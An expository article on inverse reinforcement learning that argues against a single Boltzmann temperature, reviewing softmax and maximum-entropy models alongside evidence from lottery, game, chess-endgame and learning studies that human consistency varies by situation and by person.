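# Rationality that varies by state and by person, against a single temperature, in inverse reinforcement learning

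## The demonstrator model with a single temperature

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for inferring what people want from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each step an agent might take, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Engineers use it when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can score it. Driving is a standard example. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that car makers can collect recordings cheaply from their own customers.

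The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the engineers record, and a demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions. Demonstrators make mistakes, so an inverse reinforcement learning method needs a model of how people fall short of the best option. If it assumed that every action was the best one available, it would infer from a missed turning that the driver prefers the longer road. The usual model has a single number, the temperature, which sets how random choices are and is the same for every demonstrator in every situation.

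### Rewards as weighted features

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the inverse problem, the analyst typically knows every part of the process except the reward, and has demonstrations instead.

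Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as such a process, with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). Twenty-five taxi drivers supplied the demonstrations over twelve weeks. The researchers cut their GPS traces, which covered more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips.

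The reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a)

The features f describe the step, and the weights θ set how much each feature matters. The taxi study used 22 features, which counted the miles on each category of road and the turns of each kind. Learning the reward therefore meant finding 22 weights.

Requiring weights that make every recorded trip optimal causes two problems. Setting all the weights to zero meets the requirement trivially, because every trip then ties for best. And if the drivers erred, there may be no useful weights that meet it. A probabilistic model solves the second problem by giving every possible trip some probability. The analyst can then choose the weights that make the recorded trips most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The estimated weights depend on the rule that turns value into probability.

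### The softmax choice rule

The standard rule is the softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, meaning the immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b available in that state. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choice depends on value. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The temperature μ is 1/β. The rule predates its use in machine learning, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) cites R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work for its use in economics.

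Suppose a driver has two routes, one worth 2 units more than the other. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on β and the value gap, so the odds of taking the better route are exp(2β) to 1. At β = 0.5 the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the driver takes the better route 73% of the time. At β = 2 they are about 55 to 1, or 98% of the time. These figures are the same whether the routes are worth 10 and 8 or 102 and 100.

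### The soft Bellman equation

In a one-off choice, the value of each action is given. On a whole trip, the value of a turn depends on what the driver will do at later turns, and models differ in how they treat those later choices. In the version that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls Boltzmann-rational, Q is the value of the action if the driver acts perfectly from then on. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent version, in which Q takes the driver's later randomness into account. Cundy and Filan note that this version may not have a unique solution, though this gave them no trouble in practice.

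Maximum entropy methods use yet another Q. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) − μ log π(a | s)

The second term, averaged over actions, is μ times the entropy of the policy in that state. Entropy measures how spread out the choice is, so the agent earns a bonus for randomising. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the solution in a general form, which for one constant μ becomes:

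Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = μ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/μ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/μ)

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equation, and exactly one V satisfies them. The third is the softmax rule again, with β = 1/μ. The equation is called "soft" because its second line replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation. Suppose the two routes are worth 10 and 8. The maximum is 10, while the soft value is 10.63 at μ = 2 and 10.01 at μ = 0.5. The difference comes from the entropy bonus and disappears as μ goes to zero.

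Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus as a device that lets the model count poor actions as random mistakes, so using it doesn't require believing that drivers enjoy variety for its own sake. With the bonus, any set of demonstrations has nonzero probability under the model, even when no interesting reward would make all of them optimal.

### Matching feature expectations

Ziebart and colleagues started from an idea that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng put forward in 2004, rather than from the softmax. A learner can equal the demonstrator's performance without knowing the demonstrator's reward, by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. A feature expectation is the average total of a feature along a trajectory, such as the mean number of interstate miles or hard left turns per trip. Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator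 earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

The trouble is that many policies have the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy: take the distribution over paths that matches the observed features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Where actions have certain outcomes, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

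where f(path) is the feature total along the path. The weights θ enter the derivation as multipliers that enforce the matching constraint, and they can be read as reward weights. They are also the maximum likelihood weights, since the slope of the log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones and is zero when the two agree.

A small example from the same paper shows how this model differs from a softmax over perfect-play values. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The perfect-play softmax gives the two first roads equal odds, so the route with its own first road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. In the soft Bellman equation with μ = 1, the shared road's value is higher by log 2 because it leads to a choice between two equal routes, and this doubles the road's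 odds.

On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, the maximum entropy model's most likely path covered 78.8% of the distance that the drivers drove. The perfect-play softmax reached 77.3%, and a model that always predicted the fastest route reached 72.4%. The researchers report the improvement as statistically significant, but it is only 1.5 percentage points over the perfect-play softmax.

The 2008 model handled chance only approximately, and how a model handles chance affects how willing its demonstrator is to take risks. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that weighting whole trajectories by their exponentiated reward replaces the expected value with the logarithm of the average exponentiated value. If an action leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability, its expected value is 0, but this logarithm is about 9.3. The modelled demonstrator is then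 strongly risk-seeking because of the weighting, whatever the data.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed the problem by maximising causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given what the agent has seen so far and excludes the randomness of the world. This yields the soft Bellman equation with an ordinary expectation over next states, as in the first line above. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to games with very large populations of players.

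### Why β drops out

Neither of the Ziebart papers has a β in its formulas. To see why they can do without one, divide the soft Bellman equation by μ:

Q/μ = r/μ + γ E[V/μ]

V/μ = log Σ exp(Q/μ)

This is the same equation with temperature 1 and reward r/μ. A demonstrator with weights θ and inverse temperature β therefore behaves exactly like one with weights βθ and inverse temperature 1, so fitting the model to demonstrations, however many, recovers only the product βθ. In the route example, the driver takes the better route 98% of the time whether the gap is 2 at β = 2, 4 at β = 1 or 8 at β = 0.5.

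Levine's basic model and the one in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) are the same model in different notation. The survey divides the reward by an explicit temperature τ. Levine has no temperature and uses the size of the rewards instead, so the larger the rewards, the closer the agent comes to always taking the best action.

Most methods fix β at 1. This does little harm if β really is constant, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes neither the best policy nor the ratios between weights. For example, Ziebart and colleagues reported their learned road weights in seconds, after fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Those values depend only on the ratios between weights, so they would be the same at any fixed β.

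The equivalence is exact only for the likelihood. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, and the one in the taxi study had an effect of this kind. A highly consistent demonstrator produces a large βθ, which such a penalty shrinks, so the scale is not entirely free.

### Paying for control

Emanuel Todorov reached closely related mathematics from control theory. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, introduced a class of problems in which the agent does not pick from a list of actions. It picks the probabilities of the next state directly. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, develops the idea more fully. Left alone, the system moves according to its passive dynamics p(x′ | x), for instance a random walk. The agent can impose other probabilities u(x′ | x), at a price:

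cost at x = q(x) + KL(u ‖ p)

The state cost q(x) measures how undesirable state x is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far u departs from p, and is zero when they are equal.

Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The agent can bias the coin, at a control cost. Ruling out heads altogether has a control cost of about 0.69, which is worse than the average cost of 0.5 from leaving the coin fair. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. The driver at β = 0.5 also takes the worse route 27% of the time, because β times the value gap equals 1 in both cases.

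Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onward, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). The Bellman equation, which ordinarily has a minimisation inside it, becomes

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

This is linear in z, and ordinary linear algebra solves it. If control costs μ per unit of divergence instead of 1, then z(x) = exp(−v(x)/μ) and q/μ takes the place of q. A constant μ vanishes into the scale of the costs, just as β vanished into the weights. The equation stays linear only because every z in it has the same μ, which a temperature that changed between states would not allow. (Discounting is also enough to spoil it, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, note.)

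Todorov used the scale to find shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers. He gave every step short of the destination a penalty of 40 units, which is so much larger than the control cost that the optimal behaviour is nearly deterministic. He then divided the resulting values by 40 and rounded down to get the exact shortest path lengths, about five times faster than with dynamic programming.

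Todorov's 2009 paper listed inferring goals from recorded behaviour among the uses of this framework. A year later, Dvijotham and Todorov showed that the 2008 form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning solves the inverse of a linearly solvable problem whose passive dynamics are uniform. They also solved that inverse by fitting the value function and computing the costs from it, instead of fitting the costs and solving the control problem again at each step. On a grid world, this gave the same answer about 20 times faster. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) similarly connects KL control, maximum entropy reinforcement learning and soft Q-learning, also with one constant temperature.

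All of this depends on β being a single number. If two drivers differ in β, one set of weights cannot absorb both values, yet the taxi study fitted one set to all 25 drivers. If β differs between a quiet road and a busy junction, it is not a common factor that can be moved into the weights. The model therefore assumes that μ is the same in every state and for every person.

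## How people's consistency varies with the decision and the person

The standard model, with its single temperature, already predicts that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. At β = 2, the driver in the earlier example takes the better of two routes 98% of the time when it is worth 2 units more, but only 60% of the time when it is worth 0.2 units more. Differences in error rates are therefore evidence against the model only if they occur between decisions with the same value gap, or are larger than the value gaps can explain. Studies of lotteries, strategic games, chess endgames and learning tasks have found such evidence, though some of their most striking results are compatible with a constant β.

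### Close options and low β

People may call a decision hard because the options are nearly equal in value, so it is difficult to tell which is better but a mistake matters little. They may also call it hard because the options are difficult to compare even though their values are far apart, and then a mistake loses a lot of value.

The softmax can give both kinds of decision the same choice frequencies. People pick the better option 55% of the time when β = 1 and the value gap is 0.2, and also when β = 0.1 and the gap is 2, because the product of β and the gap is 0.2 in both cases. However, the average loss per decision is ten times larger with the wider gap, at 0.9 units compared with 0.09.

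To separate these cases, an observer must know the value gap as well as the choices, and most records of everyday behaviour don't include it. In the taxi data, for example, the gap between two routes is what the analyst is trying to learn. The most useful evidence therefore comes from artificial settings, where an experimenter has fixed the payoffs in money or a computer has solved the game.

### A price or a budget for deliberation

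Thinking takes time and effort, and people economise on both. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, formalise this by having the decision-maker trade the utility of an action against the cost of the resources that go into finding it. In its simplest form, the decision-maker chooses the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) U(a) − μ KL(p ‖ p₀)

U is the utility of each option, and p₀ is the probability that the person would choose it without deliberating. The KL divergence is the control cost from Todorov's coin example, with p₀ in place of the fair coin. If p₀ is uniform, the solution is the ordinary softmax with temperature μ.

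With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. For two options and an even p₀, the divergence from p₀ is 0 nats for a person who chooses by tossing a coin, 0.368 nats for one who chooses correctly 90% of the time, and 0.693 nats for one who never makes a mistake.

Suppose first that each nat of deliberation reduces utility by a constant μ. Then β = 1/μ at every decision, even though the amount of deliberation can vary widely. At β = 1, a person facing a gap of 2.2 uses 0.368 nats and is right 90% of the time. The same person facing a gap of 0.2 uses only 0.005 nats and is right 55% of the time, because further deliberation would reduce utility by more than a better choice could add.

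Now suppose the person has a fixed budget of 0.368 nats for every decision and always uses all of it. This person is right 90% of the time, whatever the gap. A softmax gives 90% only if β equals 2.2 divided by the gap, so β must be 1 when the gap is 2.2, 11 when it is 0.2, and 0.1 when it is 22. The temperature is now the multiplier that enforces the budget, and its value depends on the decision.

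In both versions, people make more errors when there are more bad options. Suppose one option is best and nine others are worse by the same amount. A person who would be right 90% of the time with only one worse option finds the best of the ten 50% of the time if β is constant and 43% of the time if the budget is fixed. Errors therefore rise with the number of bad options even when β doesn't change, which will matter for the chess data.

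The version with a constant penalty predicts that errors become rarer as the value gap between the options grows, but the version with a fixed budget does not. Neither version explains why two decisions with the same number of options and the same value gap would have different error rates. To explain that, the penalty or the budget has to depend on something else about the decision, such as how much calculation it takes.

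### Equal gaps, unequal error rates

*Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) gives several pairs of lotteries with similar differences in expected payout. One choice was between $25 for sure and a lottery paying $18 with probability 99% and $33 with probability 1%. Another was between $26 for sure and a lottery paying $8 with probability 75% and $52 with probability 25%. In both choices, the sure payment was about $7 more than the lottery's expected payout, yet 9% of people took the lottery in the first and 42% in the second. A softmax over expected payouts would need a β of about 0.34 per dollar to produce the 9% and about 0.05 to produce the 42%.

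The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, and some people may like the risk of the $52 lottery. Their main evidence avoids both weaknesses. In one experiment, they asked 1,148 people which lottery would pay the most on average if a computer ran each one 100,000 times. The experiment had 2,220 problems, and a correct answer to any of them earned the same chance of a $10 bonus. A person with a constant β over that reward would therefore make mistakes equally often on every problem.

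People's error rates varied from problem to problem. The average was 27%, but the middle half of the problems ranged from 14% to 38%. Each problem had only about 22 answers, so chance accounts for some of this variation, but chance alone would have put the middle half between roughly 21% and 33%.

The best predictor of errors was a measure called excess dissimilarity. It lines up the outcomes of two lotteries from worst to best, adds up the differences, and subtracts the difference in expected value. For example, a lottery that pays $20 with probability 80% is worth $1.30 more on average than either a lottery that pays $21 with probability 70% or one that pays $70 with probability 21%. The excess dissimilarity is 1.4 for the $21 alternative and 21 for the $70 one. The $70 lottery scores higher because it pays much more in the best cases and much less in the middling ones, and a person has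 to weigh these against each other. Excess dissimilarity captured more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as closeness in expected value did.

Enke and Shubatt combined it with a few other features, such as the number of outcomes and whether losses were possible, into a complexity index. They then applied the index to about a million ordinary lottery choices across 11,000 problems, mostly from an existing dataset. In these choices people could follow their own tastes.

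A softmax over expected value with one β explained 46% of the variation in choice rates. Letting β depend on complexity raised this to 60%. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological model of risky choice, instead distorts the values and probabilities. With its full set of extra parameters and a constant β, it explained 58%, and adding complexity raised this to 69%. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the softmax's improvement, since the complexity index came from a separate task and the model gained only one parameter. The constant-β softmax also made systematic errors, understating how often people took the better lottery in simple problems and overstating it in complex ones.

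Consistency can also be measured without knowing which lottery is better, by checking whether people change their answers when a problem is repeated. In the larger dataset, people faced each problem five times in a row. The share who changed their answer at least once was about 35 percentage points higher in the most complex problems than in the simplest. The complexity index explained 30% of the variation in this share, while the gap in expected value explained 2% and the gap according to prospect theory 3%. Enke and Shubatt leave open the possibility that some people mixed their answers on purpose, which a softmax model can't distinguish from error.

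A single stable attitude to risk can't explain the results if β is constant. A cautious person avoids risky lotteries whether they are a little better or a little worse than a sure payment. In the data, people took high-variance lotteries less often when the lottery was the better choice, and more often when it was the worse one. Both shifts are towards 50%, as a lower β predicts. When the researchers fitted a standard utility function with constant noise, the fit implied risk aversion in the problems where the lottery was better and slight risk-seeking in those where it was worse.

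These results count against both a fixed budget for deliberation and a constant penalty on it. In complex problems, choice rates still responded to the value gap, but less steeply. A penalty that rises with complexity fits this better than either. Another possible explanation is that people switch between simple rules of thumb. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) reanalysed a lottery experiment and found that models with this kind of switching fitted most participants best. If people turn to a rule of thumb when a lottery has very many outcomes, a softmax fit will show a low β even if each person follows the rule reliably.

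Games against other people show a similar pattern. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people recruited online, across 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose one of two actions, and the payoffs depended on both choices. The players got no feedback between games and met a new opponent each time.

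The value of an action in such a game depends on what the player expects the opponent to do. One simple model assumes that the player expects the opponent to choose at random, dislikes risk to some degree, and chooses by softmax. The researchers fitted this model first with one β for all games, then with a neural network that set β from each game's payoffs. They scored both versions on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network that predicts choices directly gets 100%. The single β reached 82%, and the varying β reached 91%. The single-β model already accounts for differences in value between actions, so the 9-point gain comes from letting β vary between games.

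The improvement held on new data. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, the researchers trained both versions on the original games and tested them on 500 new games with new players. Letting β vary raised the share of variation explained from 76% to 85%. Players were assigned to games at random from the same pool, so differences between games are unlikely to come from differences between players.

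However, a flexible β can also compensate for mistakes in the model of value. One of the game features most strongly associated with noisier play was the difference between the two players' highest possible payoffs. The model counts only a player's own payoff. If some players care about fairness, the model gets their value gaps wrong in unequal games, and the network can improve its fit by lowering β there. So some of the 9 points may reflect unmodelled preferences. Some independent evidence supports attributing the rest to difficulty. People took longer over games that scored high on an index of complexity, and in the 500 new games they also felt less sure of their answers. These correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.24.

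The lottery and game results are good evidence that people's consistency varies by state. They are averages over many people, so they do not show how much individuals differ.

### Position, skill and time in chess endgames

Chess records let researchers study the decision and the person together. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these, and a file called a tablebase lists whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it made this result worse for the player, for example by turning a win into a draw. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players.

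They compared how blunders depend on the position's difficulty, the player's skill, and the time left on the clock. Their simplest measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders. In a sample with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, this share alone distinguished the two with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. The full set of difficulty measures reached 75%, and adding skill and time did not improve accuracy further.

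It is tempting to take this as strong evidence that β varies by position. But a constant β also predicts more blunders where more of the moves are blunders, just as it predicted more errors with nine bad options than with one. Anderson and colleagues supply the formula needed to check. Suppose a player is always c times as likely to choose a given sound move as a given blunder. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, the blunder rate is

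b / (c(n − b) + b)

This is a softmax with a constant β if all sound moves have one value and all blunders have another, and c is then exp(β × gap). The formula followed the shape of the data well, with c at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. In softmax terms, β times the gap is about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players. The formula gives these blunder rates:

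| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The study found that players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blunder more often when 90% of the moves are blunders than players rated 1200 do when 30% are. The table shows the same kind of reversal, 8.3% against 2.8%, though for the average player in each database. This reversal can occur even if β stays the same between positions.

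The blunder rates of stronger and weaker players also fit this picture. When the researchers plotted blunder rate against rating for each level of difficulty, on a logarithmic scale, the curves were almost parallel. Greater skill reduced blunders by about the same proportion at every level. That is roughly what follows if each player has one c and stronger players have a higher one. So at this level of detail, the chess data support variation by person and give little reason to add variation by state. (The contrast between 15 and 100 is not purely one of skill, because the amateurs were playing games with only three minutes a side.)

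The researchers then held the numbers of moves and blunders fixed. Under constant odds, nothing else about the position would help predict a blunder. But the opponent's options after each move still predicted blunders with 70% accuracy on average. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more when the opponent would have many chances to go wrong in reply. Such a blunder may be harder to recognise, which would mean a lower β. It may also do less harm, since the opponent might not take advantage, which would mean a smaller value gap and the same β. In positions with only one blunder available, players blundered less when the opponent would have many chances to go wrong. Neither explanation predicts this, and Anderson and colleagues leave it as an open question.

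The cleanest comparison is between players who faced exactly the same position. Some endgame positions occur thousands of times in the amateur games, with players of every rating. Across the 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, the times on the two clocks with 54%, and both together with 63%. Players in the same position have the same moves available and presumably all want to win, so the effect of rating is good evidence that consistency differs between people.

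However, one temperature per person cannot describe this difference. If stronger players had a higher β in every state, they would blunder less often than weaker players in every position. In several of the most common positions, the blunder rate hardly changed with rating, and in several others it rose. The researchers checked whether stronger players had a reason to give up the immediate win in the positions where they did worse. In the examples they show, the player could force a win and could do no worse than draw, so the blunder had no long-term advantage. A softmax model can fit this pattern only if β depends on the person and the state together. Stronger players might instead share a mistaken habit or look ahead in a different way, in which case their errors would not be random.

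Time pressure changes how people choose even when the available moves are the same. In the three-minute games, the blunder rate was nearly flat while players had more than about 10 seconds left, and rose sharply as the clock approached zero. The pattern held among players with similar ratings at each level of difficulty. If the state includes the clock, this is variation by state. The effect also varies by person, since extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for higher-rated players. The evidence is observational, and players who run short of time may differ in other ways from those who don't.

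Players, however, blundered more often on moves they had thought about for longer, even in the same position with the same time remaining. This is probably because players slow down when they do not know what to do. A long pause is therefore not a good sign of a careful, reliable choice. If time is a fair measure of thought, the result also suggests that players don't give every move the same amount of thought.

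Whether people are less consistent in unfamiliar situations is harder to establish from these studies. A chess rating reflects talent as well as practice, and Anderson and colleagues compare different players, not the same player before and after training. A position can also be common in the database without being familiar to a given player. Stronger players did worse in some common positions, so frequency doesn't guarantee that experience will help. Zhu and colleagues deliberately excluded practice to observe people's first attempt at each game. Their results show that the noise in people's choices differs a great deal between new situations, but not how quickly it would fall with repetition. A model in which β rises with experience is plausible, but these studies don't show how large the rise should be.

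### Whether a person's temperature carries over between tasks

A person-specific temperature is most useful if it is a stable trait, because an analyst could then estimate it in one setting and apply it in another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each did three learning tasks in one session.

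In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the reversal task, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed without warning. In the memory task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture in a set of two to five, from feedback that was always accurate. The researchers fitted a learning model to each task. The models for the butterfly and reversal tasks included a softmax over learned values, while the model for the memory task used a different noise parameter.

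The average temperature was 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the reversal task, which correspond to inverse temperatures of about 10.5 and 3. The spread between people also depended on the task. In the reversal task the standard deviation was 0.15, so people one standard deviation below and above the average had temperatures of 0.18 and 0.48. With a value gap of 0.5, they would choose the better box 94% and 74% of the time. In the butterfly task the standard deviation was 0.0087, and the same calculation gives 99.7% and 99.2%. The researchers used hierarchical fitting where they could, which pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so the true spread may be somewhat wider.

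Eckstein and colleagues found that every parameter they compared across tasks, including noise, varied more between tasks than between people within a task. This may be partly because randomness was useful in the reversal task, where someone who never tries the other box will be slow to notice that the coin has moved. A high fitted temperature can therefore reflect sensible exploration rather than carelessness.

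People who were noisy in one task were somewhat more likely to be noisy in another. After controlling for age, noise in the butterfly task predicted noise in the reversal task with a standardised coefficient of 0.28, and noise in the memory task with a coefficient of 0.19. The coefficient between the reversal and memory tasks was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. These two tasks had the least in common, so noisiness may carry over only between similar settings.

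Coefficients can also be low because individual estimates are imprecise. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated participants who each had the same parameters in all three tasks, and fitted them in the same way. The human correlations for noise were significantly lower than the simulated ones for two of the three pairs of tasks, so imprecision does not explain all of the inconsistency between tasks. Only the butterfly and memory tasks agreed about as well as the method allowed.

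Noise declined with age from childhood into early adulthood and then levelled off, and the researchers found no significant difference between tasks in the shape of this decline. So people differ in consistency in ways that extend beyond one task, but an analyst can't use the β from one task for another.

Comparisons of β between learning tasks have another weakness, which is that the values are estimates inside the fitted model rather than payoffs shown on a screen. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (2017) describes value and temperature as "two sides of the same coin," so some of the difference between 0.095 and 0.33 could come from how the models represent value. The chess comparisons at a fixed position and the repeated lottery choices don't have this problem.

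*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) reports a more controlled experiment, which separately varied how noisy wins and losses were and how volatile they were, meaning how much the underlying chances changed over time. The fitted inverse temperature was lower when either wins or losses were noisier, but volatility had no detectable effect on it. Because the analysis allowed each person a separate baseline, this is evidence of variation by state in the same people. In a simulation check, the method recovered the inverse temperature well except when it was very low, which is where good estimates matter most for a model with varying temperatures.

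In some tasks one temperature per person is enough. *Prefrontal cortex stimulation normalizes deficient adaptive learning from outcome contingencies* (2024) compared healthy volunteers with people in a low mood on a learning task with six blocks. An earlier study had found no change in inverse temperature between blocks, so the researchers tried a model with one value per person across all six, as well as one with a separate value for each block. The group differences they had predicted appeared only in the single-value model. They had not registered this choice of model in advance, which weakens the evidence, but the result illustrates a drawback of using six temperatures per person, since each must be estimated from fewer choices.

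## How the temperature sets the weight of each demonstration

Anderson and colleagues found that some chess players blunder more than others in the same position, and drivers presumably differ in a similar way. If one driver reliably takes the better road and another often doesn't, the first driver's recordings are better evidence of what drivers want. A model with a separate β for each person allows for this automatically, because β affects how strongly each demonstration changes the learned reward. A model with a single temperature gives both drivers' recordings the same weight.

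To isolate the effect, suppose that all the demonstrators share one reward and that the analyst knows each person's β.

### A gradient with one β per person

Fitting by maximum likelihood usually starts from a guess at the weights θ and repeatedly moves them along the gradient, the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest. For a demonstrator with β = 1, the gradient equals the observed feature expectations minus the predicted ones, a difference we can call the mismatch.

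Beliaev and Pedarsani derive the gradient for demonstrators who differ in β. (Their full model also lets each person misjudge the reward, which makes no difference to this step.) They first absorb βᵢ into the weights, as before, so that person i has weights uᵢ = βᵢθ and an inverse temperature of 1. The slope of that person's log-likelihood Lᵢ with respect to uᵢ is therefore the ordinary mismatch:

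∂Lᵢ/∂uᵢ = f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ

Here f̃ᵢ stands for the person's observed feature expectations and f̄ᵢ for the ones that the model predicts for that person. A small change in θ changes uᵢ by βᵢ times as much, so the chain rule gives

∇L = Σᵢ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

Each person's mismatch is multiplied by that person's β. The product is the person's pull on the weights.

Suppose driver A has β = 4 and driver B has β = 0.5. A drives 0.1 miles more on the interstate per trip than the current weights predict, and B drives 0.1 miles less. A adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to the gradient for the interstate weight, and B subtracts 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A's mismatch has 8 times the effect of B's, although both are the same size. The total is 0.35, so the fit raises the weight.

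In a pooled fit, both mismatches have the same multiplier and cancel, so the weight doesn't change. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that their method reduces to the standard one when every βᵢ is 1 and nobody misjudges the reward. Using 10 instead of 1 for everyone wouldn't help, since A and B would still influence the weight equally.

The multiplier makes sense because β measures how much a person's behaviour depends on the reward. If B's β were 0, B would choose at random under any reward. Any mismatch in B's record would then be due to chance, and changing the weights would not improve the prediction.

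### The pull of a single choice

A's pull is 8 times B's only when their mismatches are equal, and mismatches also depend on β. In the simplest case, a person chooses once between two roads whose values differ by 1. Under the softmax, the person takes the better road with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). If the person takes the better road, the mismatch is 1 − p, and the pull on the estimated gap is β(1 − p). If the person takes the worse road, the pull is −βp.

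| | A (β = 4) | B (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the better road | 98.2% | 62.2% |
| Pull after taking the better road | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| Pull after taking the worse road | −3.93 | −0.31 |
| Average squared pull | 0.283 | 0.059 |

When both drivers take the better road, B's choice changes the estimate of the gap between the roads more than A's does. The model already gave A a 98.2% chance of taking that road, so seeing A do so changes the estimate little. A affects the estimate mainly through rare mistakes, each of which changes it about 13 times as much as one of B's. If A took the worse road more than 1.8% of the time, the gap would have to be smaller than estimated.

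At the true gap, each driver's positive and negative pulls average to zero. The average of their squares is positive and measures how precisely the choices determine the gap.

### Pull and information

The average squared pull is called the Fisher information. For one choice with a value gap of 1, it is

β² p(1 − p)

Each choice gives 0.283 units of information for A and 0.059 for B, a ratio of 4.8. With many choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of the total information. After 100 choices, the standard error is about 0.19 for A and 0.41 for B. B would need about 480 choices to match the standard error A reaches with 100.

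As β rises, β² grows because behaviour becomes more sensitive to the gap, but p(1 − p) shrinks because the person's choices become more predictable. For a gap of 1, their product peaks at about 0.44 when β is near 2.4 and the person is right about 92% of the time. A is past this peak. Someone with a β of about 6.6 provides no more information about the size of the gap than B, and someone with a β of 10 provides less than a tenth as much.

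The most informative β also depends on the decision, since information peaks when β times the gap is about 2.4. For a gap of 0.2, A provides 55 times as much information as B. For a gap of 5, B provides far more than A, because A would take the worse road only about once in 500 million choices.

Perfectly consistent choices show which option is better, but not by how much. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this with a choice between an action worth 0 and an action worth an unknown positive whole number. A perfectly rational person always takes the valuable action, so the observer learns nothing about the number. A softmax chooser takes the valuable action with a probability that is different for each number, so an observer who knows β and the exact probability can work out the number.

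That last condition is demanding. At β = 1, a person makes a mistake once in about 22,000 choices if the action is worth 10, and once in about 60,000 if it is worth 11. No realistic record of choices could distinguish the two values. But Chan and colleagues found a benefit with limited data too. They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in 20 small random decision problems, each with 10 states and 64 possible rewards. After 30 steps of behaviour, an observer with the correct model inferred the reward better from a softmax chooser with β = 10 than from a perfectly rational one.

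How much better one option is than another matters when an observer wants to predict or plan in a new situation. If a driver always takes the coast road, an observer knows that it is better than the inland road, but not whether it would still be better with a $5 toll. A driver who occasionally takes the inland road provides evidence about whether it would.

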